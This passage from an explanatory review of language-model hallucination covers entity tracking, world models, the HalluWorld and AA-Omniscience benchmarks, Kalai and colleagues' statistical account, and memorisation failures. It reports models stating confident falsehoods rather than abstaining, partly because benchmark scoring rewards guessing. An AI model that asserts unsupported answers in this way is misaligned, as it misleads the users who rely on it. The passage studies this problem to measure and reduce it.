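This approach often gives the right answer, but Tang and colleagues found that it handles removal badly. When the text describes removing a jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar with a tag that suppresses the word "jar" in general, not just as an answer about Box 2. They used this finding to predict new kinds of error, confirmed that the models made them, and partly corrected the problem by cancelling the tag. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also describes an updating mechanism that depends on retrieval, using texts that swap the contents of boxes.

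A person with the text in front of them might also work out the contents of Box 1 only when asked, so the lack of a continuously updated picture of the scene is not in itself a fault. But it does mean that correct answers about single objects are weak evidence that a language model represents the whole scene.

### Representations that exist but go unused

Lepori and colleagues found that a model's activations can contain the relevant structure even when the model fails to use it. They assigned everyday words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long list of words generated by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the activations for words in neighbouring squares became more alike, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

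The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to a new word. Open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families reached only about 40 percent accuracy on the smaller, 4 × 4 grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. The models could learn the rule from examples, and their activations encoded the grid, but they struggled to combine the two.

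GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which generate reasoning before answering, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. The researchers could not inspect these models' activations, so they could not tell whether the models had no internal representation of the grid or had one and failed to use it.

Matsutani and colleagues showed that the right prompt can get a model to use a representation it otherwise leaves unused. They put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question, each with the words assigned to different squares. Accuracy rose, although probes could decode the grid equally well with and without the demonstrations. The researchers then removed the grid information from the activations and measured how much more damage this did than removing an equally large random component. The difference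 was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations, which is evidence that the models were relying on the grid more. Part of the improvement came instead from shortcuts the models learned from the demonstrations, such as ruling out some of the possible answers.

### Hallucination as a mismatch with a reference world

Liu and colleagues, whose Sherlock Holmes example showed how much definitions of hallucination differ, propose to settle such disagreements by specifying a reference world. This is an external standard of truth, such as a document, a database or the rules and current position of a chess game. It is separate from any world model inside the language model. Their definition has four parts:

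- **A reference world, W = (S, H, R).** S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories, such as instructions and earlier messages, and R is the set of rules that determine which combinations are allowed.
- **A view function, V.** For an input x, V(W, x) is the part of the world that is relevant and available to the model.
- **A conflict policy, P.** This determines which source prevails when sources disagree.
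- **A truth function, T.** For each claim c, T_{W,P}(x, c) gives one of three values: true, false or unknown.

Let C(y) be the set of claims in an output y. The output contains a hallucination if and only if

there is a claim c in C(y) for which T_{W,P}(x, c) = false.

In the Holmes example, the passage gives his address as 221B Baker Street, but the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. If the reference world includes both the passage and real-world facts, whether this answer counts as a hallucination depends on the conflict policy.

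| Claim in the answer | The passage is the only authority | Real-world facts override the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Holmes is fictional | Unknown | True |
| Holmes has no real address | False | True |
| **Verdict** | **Hallucination** | **No hallucination** |

If the model instead answered "221B Baker Street", the verdicts would reverse. The definition does not determine which policy is right, but it requires anyone who reports a hallucination rate to state which policy they used.

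The definition deliberately excludes unsupported claims that are not false. T returns "true" for a lucky guess at Tilda Varrow's birthday, for example. In another case, a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital, but the model falsely names a capital and adds that the country has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues classify the population claim as unknown, so on its own it would not be a hallucination, even though the model made the number up. This standard is too lenient for tasks that require support, such as summarising a contract. One remedy would be to count "unknown" as a failure in those tasks.

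The definition applies to one claim at a time, so it can also miss bad reasoning. An argument with true premises and a true conclusion passes even if the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

Liu and colleagues also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, excluding cases where a model has learned to sound confident despite being uncertain. But their formula uses only the output, so it can't distinguish a false bluff from any other false claim. A researcher would need evidence from inside the model to do that.

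### HalluWorld

A computer can apply the definition if the reference world is a simulation. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this principle, with three settings. The gridworld setting has 839 questions about rooms containing objects, doors and hazards such as fire and floods. The chess setting has 350 questions about positions from real puzzles, which the researchers altered by adding random moves. The terminal setting has 529 questions about records of an AI agent doing software tasks by typing commands into a computer.

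The researchers ask five types of question, which they call probes although the questions do not examine activations. The table gives the error rates of GPT-5.5 with thinking, which had the lowest overall rate in each setting.

| Type | What the model must do | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Report something directly visible | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory | Track something across earlier observations or moves | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
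| Causal | Identify causes or predict consequences | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Uncertainty | Recognise when the evidence does not settle the answer | 0.1% | Not tested | 23.1% |
| Compound | Combine several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.5 had different weaknesses in the gridworld and terminal settings, which a single hallucination rate would not show. In the gridworld, it almost never misreported what was in front of it but was wrong about a quarter of the time on causal questions, such as which squares a flood would leave passable. In the terminal setting, its main weakness was answering when it should have said that the evidence was insufficient.

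Some errors arose even though the model had the information it needed. In one gridworld level, Claude Opus 4.6 answered wrongly 28.4 percent of the time without a notice board stating the rules and 42.0 percent of the time with an accurate one.

Thinking had mixed effects. In chess, it reduced GPT-5.5's overall error rate from 48.3 to 0.3 percent. In the terminal setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2 to 86.2 percent as its thinking allowance increased from zero to the maximum. In the gridworld, thinking slightly reduced Sonnet's perceptual errors but raised its causal errors from 19.7 to 24.0 percent, and Opus showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that a longer simulation gives a model more chances to produce a plausible but wrong intermediate state, but they did not test this. Models without thinking also had only 256 tokens for an answer, while thinking models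 had about 16,000 more, so part of the gain in the other settings may come from having room to calculate.

HalluWorld measures only outputs. A wrong prediction about a flood could come from a missing representation of the room, an inaccurate one, or a correct one that the model did not use.

### Do models hallucinate because they lack a world model?

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) argues that hallucination follows from training a model to predict text, because this rewards plausible continuations and does not require the model to maintain a consistent state. A system with an explicit state could compare its predictions with what happens and correct itself.

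They tested the broader argument with FLUX, a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Agents that trained on a simulator and had direct access to the game's state won about 79 percent of games, while language models working from text won 11 percent. The language models made illegal moves and lost track of the state. But the simulator-trained agents had practised the game, so the gap reflects training as well as access to the state. Win rate also doesn't measure hallucination, since a player can describe the board correctly and still lose by choosing a bad move.

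A language model said to "lack" a world model may have any of three different faults. Suppose that in a text, someone moves a jar from Box 2 to Box 5, and the model answers that the jar is in Box 2. The model may have no representation of where the jar is, it may have one that still places the jar in Box 2, or it may have one that correctly places the jar in Box 5 but has no effect on the answer. All three faults produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies.

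A language model can sometimes answer correctly without a world model. CodeLlama-13B often answered correctly about one box without representing all seven. A world model matters more when a question depends on the whole situation, or when conditions change in a way that shortcuts do not cover. In those cases, the language model could learn to track the state, or a separate program could do it.

The claim fits best when the world model is inaccurate. The taxi models' maps contained streets that do not exist, and the models with less coherent maps also performed worse on detours. Training on varied routes helped, and better data or a different training objective may help in other domains.

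If a language model doesn't use its world model, improving that representation may not help. The models Lepori and colleagues studied had already encoded the grid, and Matsutani and colleagues raised accuracy with demonstrations that didn't change how well the grid could be read from the model's representations.

Many factual hallucinations do not fit any of the three. A language model could represent the calendar perfectly and still lack Tilda Varrow's birthday, because no rule determines it. Extending "world model" to include every stored fact would let a defender of the claim count the missing birthday as a gap in the world model. But almost any false statement would then count as a world-model failure, and the term would no longer explain why the language model made it.

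Even this broader version does not explain why a model answers when it could abstain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an excellent internal world model can still hallucinate by making overconfident statements from partial information, while one with a poor world model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. In the terminal results, for example, GPT-5.5 made few mistakes about what the record contained but was wrong on 23.1 percent of the uncertainty questions. A better understanding of computers would not have supplied the information missing from the record.

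## Why training produces confident claims without support

A language model with no evidence about Tilda Varrow's birthday will often name a date instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues offered a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and revised it for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining leads models to state falsehoods about certain facts even if the training data contains no mistakes. Developers then judge the models by scores that favour guessing over declining to answer.

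### From writing valid text to recognising it

The mathematical part of the argument links two tasks, producing valid text and telling valid text from errors. If a model's probabilities are a poor guide to which texts are valid, the model will also produce errors. The proof uses these quantities:

- **X** is the set of plausible texts. It divides into the valid texts, V, and the errors, E. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
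- **p** is the distribution from which the training texts come. It contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- **p̂** is the model's distribution, so p̂(x) is the probability that the model produces the text x.
- **err** = p̂(E) is the probability that the model produces an error.

Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels a text valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. They imagine testing it on a mixture in which half the texts come from p and half are errors picked evenly from E. The share of texts that it labels wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". They then prove that

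err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, equals |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the classifier labels valid. It is the difference between how often the model's output falls in T and how often text from the training distribution does.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

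Suppose the valid texts that the classifier rejects make up a share m of the training distribution. They add m/2 to err_iiv, because valid texts are half of the test. The model's own output falls outside T with probability at least m − δ. Each valid text outside T has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the output. The remainder, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

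For an example, take only the 365 sentences that could state Varrow's birthday, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. Suppose everyone who writes about her gives 9 March, but none of those texts reached the model, so it gives every date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true one, but the true one makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. T is empty, which makes δ zero, and

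err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.997.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem accounts for this through δ. The model gives that answer with probability 1, while the people who write about Varrow never give it, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster meets a similar requirement if their average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model produced the texts in T too often, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such simple improvements. A pretrained model that imitates confident writers will therefore write confidently, even about people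 it has no information about. Post-training can break the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues think it should, so the theorem explains where hallucinations start but not why chatbots still produce them after post-training.

### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound matters only where valid texts are hard to recognise. Correct spelling is easy to recognise because the same regularities recur throughout the data and apply to sentences the model has never seen. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a million other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out Varrow's.

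Models make some errors even when there is a pattern to learn, because they represent it badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, but the model processes text as tokens rather than letters, which makes letters harder to count. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, were more limited because they predicted each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases. It can't reliably choose "her mind" for one and "his mind" for the other, so it is wrong at least half the time, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

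Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts that follow no pattern is at least roughly the singleton rate. The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact appearing exactly once in the data.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's estimate, published by I. J. Good in 1953, of how likely the next item in a sample is to be new. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million concern people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, such as Albert Einstein, and 20 million concern people whose birthday appears once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 0.2. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the rest of the data does not give that person's birthday. The removed statement stands in for the next one somebody might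 write, so about 20 percent of new birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated model makes such statements about as often as people do, but it has to guess the dates, and nearly all of its guesses are wrong.

The facts that appear once in the data measure how much is missing from it. The theorem does not imply that the model gets those particular facts wrong, and the model may have stored many of them.

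With N training examples and a singleton rate of sr, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question c, and the formula uses its smallest value, which is 364 for birthdays. In the example, the two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, leaving a bound of about 0.18 minus δ. With only 1,000 examples, the second correction would exceed 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. For large N, the bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is about the singleton rate.

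The analysis makes strict assumptions. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of every other answer. This fits birthdays better than birthplaces, because a person's name often gives a clue to their country of birth. The training examples are also assumed to be error-free dialogues about the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect error rates to be higher in practice. They report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirms the predicted relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

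Invented references to books and articles fit the account less well. Authors list their publications on personal pages, CVs and publication servers, so few titles should be singletons, meaning they appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be worse than databases at storing titles. That is plausible, but if so, the singleton rate does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

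### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli draw a stronger conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They define a formal world in which a computable function f gives the correct output f(s) for every input string s. They say a model hallucinates if its output differs from f(s) for at least one input.

Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the possible inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and all the models in some class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. They then choose f so that f(s₁) differs from h₁'s output on s₁, f(s₂) differs from h₂'s output on s₂, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one input. If f(sᵢ) instead differs from the outputs of all the first i models, every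 model is wrong about infinitely many inputs. The class can include every model that runs within a fixed polynomial time limit. Xu and colleagues argue that the real world is more complicated than their formal one, so real models must hallucinate too.

The proof is sound, but it defines hallucination much more broadly than usual. Each input has a single correct output, and any other output counts as a hallucination. If a model answers "I don't know" to s₇, the construction makes the correct answer something else, so the abstention counts as a hallucination. The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, not that every model must assert falsehoods. The proof also chooses the correct answers so that each listed model gets some wrong, and it doesn't show how often those models would be wrong about questions people ask.

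A model can avoid false claims by abstaining whenever it lacks support, as the staff-database program does when it leaves a line blank. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2024 and 2025 showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. Abstaining means giving up some valid text, and how much is worth giving up depends on the harm a wrong answer would do.

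### Why post-training leaves models guessing

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, but so far it has only partly done so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

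Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 60 percent confident in an answer, guessing earns an expected 0.6 points and abstaining earns 0, so it should guess. It should also guess at 1 percent confidence, since the expected score is still 0.01 points.

A penalty for errors changes this. Let t be the confidence above which a model ought to answer, and let each error cost t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. Guessing at 60 percent confidence now earns an expected

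0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so abstaining is better. At exactly 75 percent confidence the two options tie, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for guessing at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, and only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its grading instructions could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini did better on accuracy, answering 20.6 percent correctly, compared with 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8 percent wrongly because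 it abstained much more often.

This shows that common scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained on ordinary scores with one trained on scores that penalise wrong answers. Other parts of post-training could also encourage guessing, for example if raters prefer confident answers. OpenAI did release GPT-5-mini, which abstains often, despite its lower accuracy score.

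### Telling the model what an error costs

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a model might be told that correct answers earn 1 point, errors lose 3 and abstentions score 0. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues prefer changing existing benchmarks to adding new hallucination tests, because developers focus most on the established scores.

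One experiment tested a way to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With ordinary questions, this check reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy for all four models, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. A developer who cared about accuracy would therefore reject it. With an open rubric, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

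The result at zero penalty is less impressive than it looks. Because the rubric ruled out abstaining, the researchers replaced the consistency check with a different technique, a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, so there was little chance of abstentions lowering accuracy. The consistency check also raised scores under a penalty of 1 when the models were not told about the penalty. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Penalising errors was therefore enough to make the check worth adopting.

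Stating the penalty also keeps a cautious model from losing points for abstaining on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. Its error rate also rose, to 76.7 percent, which shows that an instruction could reverse much of its earlier restraint.

However, models do not adjust enough. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty for errors rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model can follow a rule about 75 percent confidence only if it can estimate its own confidence, and these estimates were too high.

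Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A chatbot therefore has to infer that a wrong elevator weight limit matters more than a wrongly expanded acronym, and a benchmark that always states the stakes doesn't test whether it can. Sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstained also leaves out hedged answers, such as "probably in autumn", which may be the most useful reply to a question about a birthday.

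### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and records abstentions. The questions cover law, health, software and other fields, and models must answer without search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but do not state a numerical penalty. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

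Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers. The benchmark reports

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate leaves out questions the model answered correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it is wrong overall.

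Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the current version, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 percent. The difference implies that about 12 percent of all its answers were wrong. Since 21 percent were not correct, its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57 percent. The table combines this with the results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Figures marked "about" are calculated from the company's rounded figures.

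| Model | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high reasoning | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high reasoning | about 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. The rate can even rise when a model improves. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, and it would abstain or give a partially correct answer on the other 9. If it learned the answers to those 9 and nothing else changed, it would still get 12 wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57 to 100 percent. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest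 rate on the list, at 8 percent.

The Gemini results show that a capable model can abstain on most of the questions it cannot answer. Models have also improved on the net score. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's score of 67 understates the progress since then.

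Which model is most reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The net score deducts 1 point for each error, and Fable 5.2 leads. With a 3-point penalty, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon would be about level, at 43 and 44. With a 9-point penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 17 and Fable 5.2 about −29. Either model might answer differently if told the penalty.

Artificial Analysis also counts hallucination in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on these questions makes up 10 percent of the total and avoiding hallucination another 5 percent. This partly answers the call for mainstream scores that reward abstention, though a developer can still gain more from the other 85 percent.

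## Memorisation failures: facts not stored, not recalled or stored wrongly

A benchmark score shows how often a model answers wrongly, but not why. Some wrong answers come from failures of memory, in which the model did not store a fact, stored it but failed to recall it, or stored it wrongly.

In an encoding failure, the model's weights do not contain the fact. For example, if the training data contained no text about Tilda Varrow, the model would not have stored her birthday. In a recall failure, the weights contain the fact but the model does not recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can say Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but cannot name the band that played its first gig there. A model can also store a fact wrongly. If the training data included the misprint on Varrow's staff page, the model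 may have learned that her birthday is 9 May instead of 9 March.

All three failures can produce the same error, such as a wrong date, but they need different remedies. More data or a larger model may fix a failure to store a fact, while a failure to recall it calls for training that helps the model use what it has stored. If the model stored the fact wrongly, someone has to correct the data.

### What the training data contained

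Researchers can investigate a wrong answer by searching the training data for the right one. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 10,923 prompts covering nine kinds of task. Software split the responses into single claims and checked each against a reference, such as a catalogue of published programs. The researchers then searched large collections of pretraining text for some of the false claims and sorted the errors into three types.

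| Type | What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | A model names the wrong college for a US senator |
| B | A false version, or a fact that the model took out of context | A model's code imports a software package that does not exist |
| C | Neither | A model invents a birthday for Varrow, whom no text mentions |

The senator errors came from questions about whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no. When models named the wrong college for a senator, the right one was often in the training data. In those cases, missing data was not the cause, but searching the data cannot show whether the model failed to store the fact or stored it and failed to recall it.

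Models writing Python programs imported packages that are not listed in the Python Package Index, the language's public catalogue, and many of those names appeared word for word in the training data. A line of code that imports an unlisted package isn't necessarily a mistake, since the package might exist on the programmer's own computer. It becomes a false claim when a model copies it into a program for someone else. The training data supports this false claim, as it would a repeated misprint.

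GPT-4 got 4 to 86 percent of its claims wrong, depending on the task. These rates are a poor guide to how often current models are wrong, but the classification does not depend on the rates.

A stored fact can also become false later. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, warn that models may give outdated health advice because medical recommendations change after training. In such cases the model has correctly memorised a recommendation that doctors have since dropped.

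Economic statistics are a subtler case because agencies publish a first figure and then revise it. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked models for past values and found that they mixed first figures with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for neighbouring periods. Suppose an agency first reports growth of 2.0 percent and later revises it to 3.0, and both figures are in a model's training data. If the model answers 2.5, it gives a figure the agency never published. The model could have blended the figures when it stored them or when it recalled them, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

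### Testing storage and recall separately

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so Calderon and colleagues used models' answers to infer what they had stored. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has ten questions for each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, a source that was probably in every model's training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the band Friends Again formed a Scottish band called Love and Money.

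| What the questions test | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The model completes the article's opening, which stops just before Paterson's name, or reads the same text and answers a question about the bassist |
| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? |
| Knowledge, reverse | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? |
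| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions, each with four possible answers |

The answer to a direct question appears in the article after the thing the question asks about, and the answer to a reverse question appears before it. The two direct questions are worded differently from each other, as are the two reverse questions.

The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, and collected eight responses to every question, about 4.5 million in all. Another model graded them. If a question q received c correct and i incorrect responses, its grade is

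g(q) = c / (c + i).

A model counts as encoding a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions, and as knowing it if g(q) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

The asymmetry is deliberate. The article's opening does not contain Paterson's name, so a model that supplies it has presumably stored it, and one success is enough to show this. A failure is weaker evidence, because a model might continue the sentence in some other reasonable way, so a second encoding task is used to ask for the name directly. A model counts as knowing the fact only if it still answers correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. We would not normally say that someone knew who the bassist was if they could name him only after reading most of the encyclopedia entry.

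Calderon and colleagues always switched thinking off for the encoding questions, because a model might use it to work out an answer it had not stored. They measured knowledge with thinking both on and off.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled even with thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
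| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The small remainder in each row consists of facts that a model did not encode but answered correctly with thinking, perhaps by inference.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall about 26 percent of all the facts, and GPT-5 about 34 percent. Thinking allowed models trained to use it to recall 40 to 65 percent of such facts. Even with thinking, recall failures accounted for more than 70 percent of the facts GPT-5.2 did not know, and for a larger share in the stronger models.

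A model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall. In the Gemma 3 models, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent, but recall failures rose from 13 to 32 percent.

The scoring rule accounts for part of the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99 percent of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), a gap of 33 points from the rule alone. The real effect must be smaller, because results for the same fact are not independent, and Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference. A fairer comparison uses just the direct questions, which follow the order of the article. GPT-5 passed both of them for 82.9 percent of the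 facts it had encoded, so even under favourable conditions it failed to recall about one encoded fact in six, which is still a lot, though well below a third.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall is worst for facts from obscure pages. Calderon and colleagues compared the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the obscure pages and 99.5 percent of those from the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the obscure pages and 84.6 percent of those from the popular ones, a gap of more than 21 points.

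Earlier researchers usually attributed errors about rare facts to models lacking the capacity to store them. That explanation still fits small models such as Gemma 3 4B, which encoded far fewer of the obscure facts than of the popular ones. For the large models, recall is the bigger problem, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Developers probably favour Wikipedia as training data, so even its obscure pages are a poor guide to how models handle facts that appear only once, such as in an obituary. The singleton rate counts facts of this kind, and a model may never have stored them.

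Models also struggle with reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues called this the "reversal curse" after finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer "What is B?" In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74 percent when it reversed that order. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

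Calderon and colleagues argue against the explanation that a model stores the link in one direction only. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers reason that if a model can pick out Love and Money as Paterson's band, it must have the association in both directions and only fail to produce the name unprompted.

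The multiple-choice result shows that the weights contain the fact, but not how they store it. The options for the Paterson question were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. With those names in the context, a model could start from each band and check who played bass in it, which is the direction it learned the fact in. A link that ran only from band to bassist would therefore be enough to pick the right option, but not to produce the band's name without the options.

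### Whether the encoding test rewards guessing

The encoding questions come with preceding text, about 116 words on average, which a model might use to guess an answer it never stored. Someone who reads that a band formed in Glasgow in 1985 can at least guess that its bassist has a Scottish name. If many of the successes were guesses, the true encoding rate would be lower than 95 to 98 percent, and some apparent recall failures would be encoding failures.

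Calderon and colleagues used software to select facts classified as impossible to guess from the preceding text. The small models' weak results also suggest that the facts were hard to guess, since Gemma 3 1B was given the same text as GPT-5 and encoded only 14 percent of them. The leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99. That mark required essentially every graded response to be right, and a lucky guess would rarely be right eight times in a row.

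An informed guess might still succeed, though. A large model knows more about Glasgow's music scene than a small one, so it may guess better, and it may make the same good guess every time. Switching off thinking stops the model from writing out an inference, but it can still make one internally. A stronger check would use the same tasks on facts from after the model's training data ends, where any success would have to come from guessing. Until someone runs that check, 95 to 98 percent is best read as an upper estimate. Guessing is unlikely to explain most of it, because few articles narrow a name down to one possibility.

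Smaller models also provide evidence of stored but inaccessible facts. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used questions that require several linked facts. They supplied up to ten related facts from documents, after removing any that contained the answer. One copy of the model learned to write the missing links, and a second, unchanged copy answered using the combined list. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on three sets of questions from 24.4 to 31.3 percent. The answering copy and the supplied facts stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the links.

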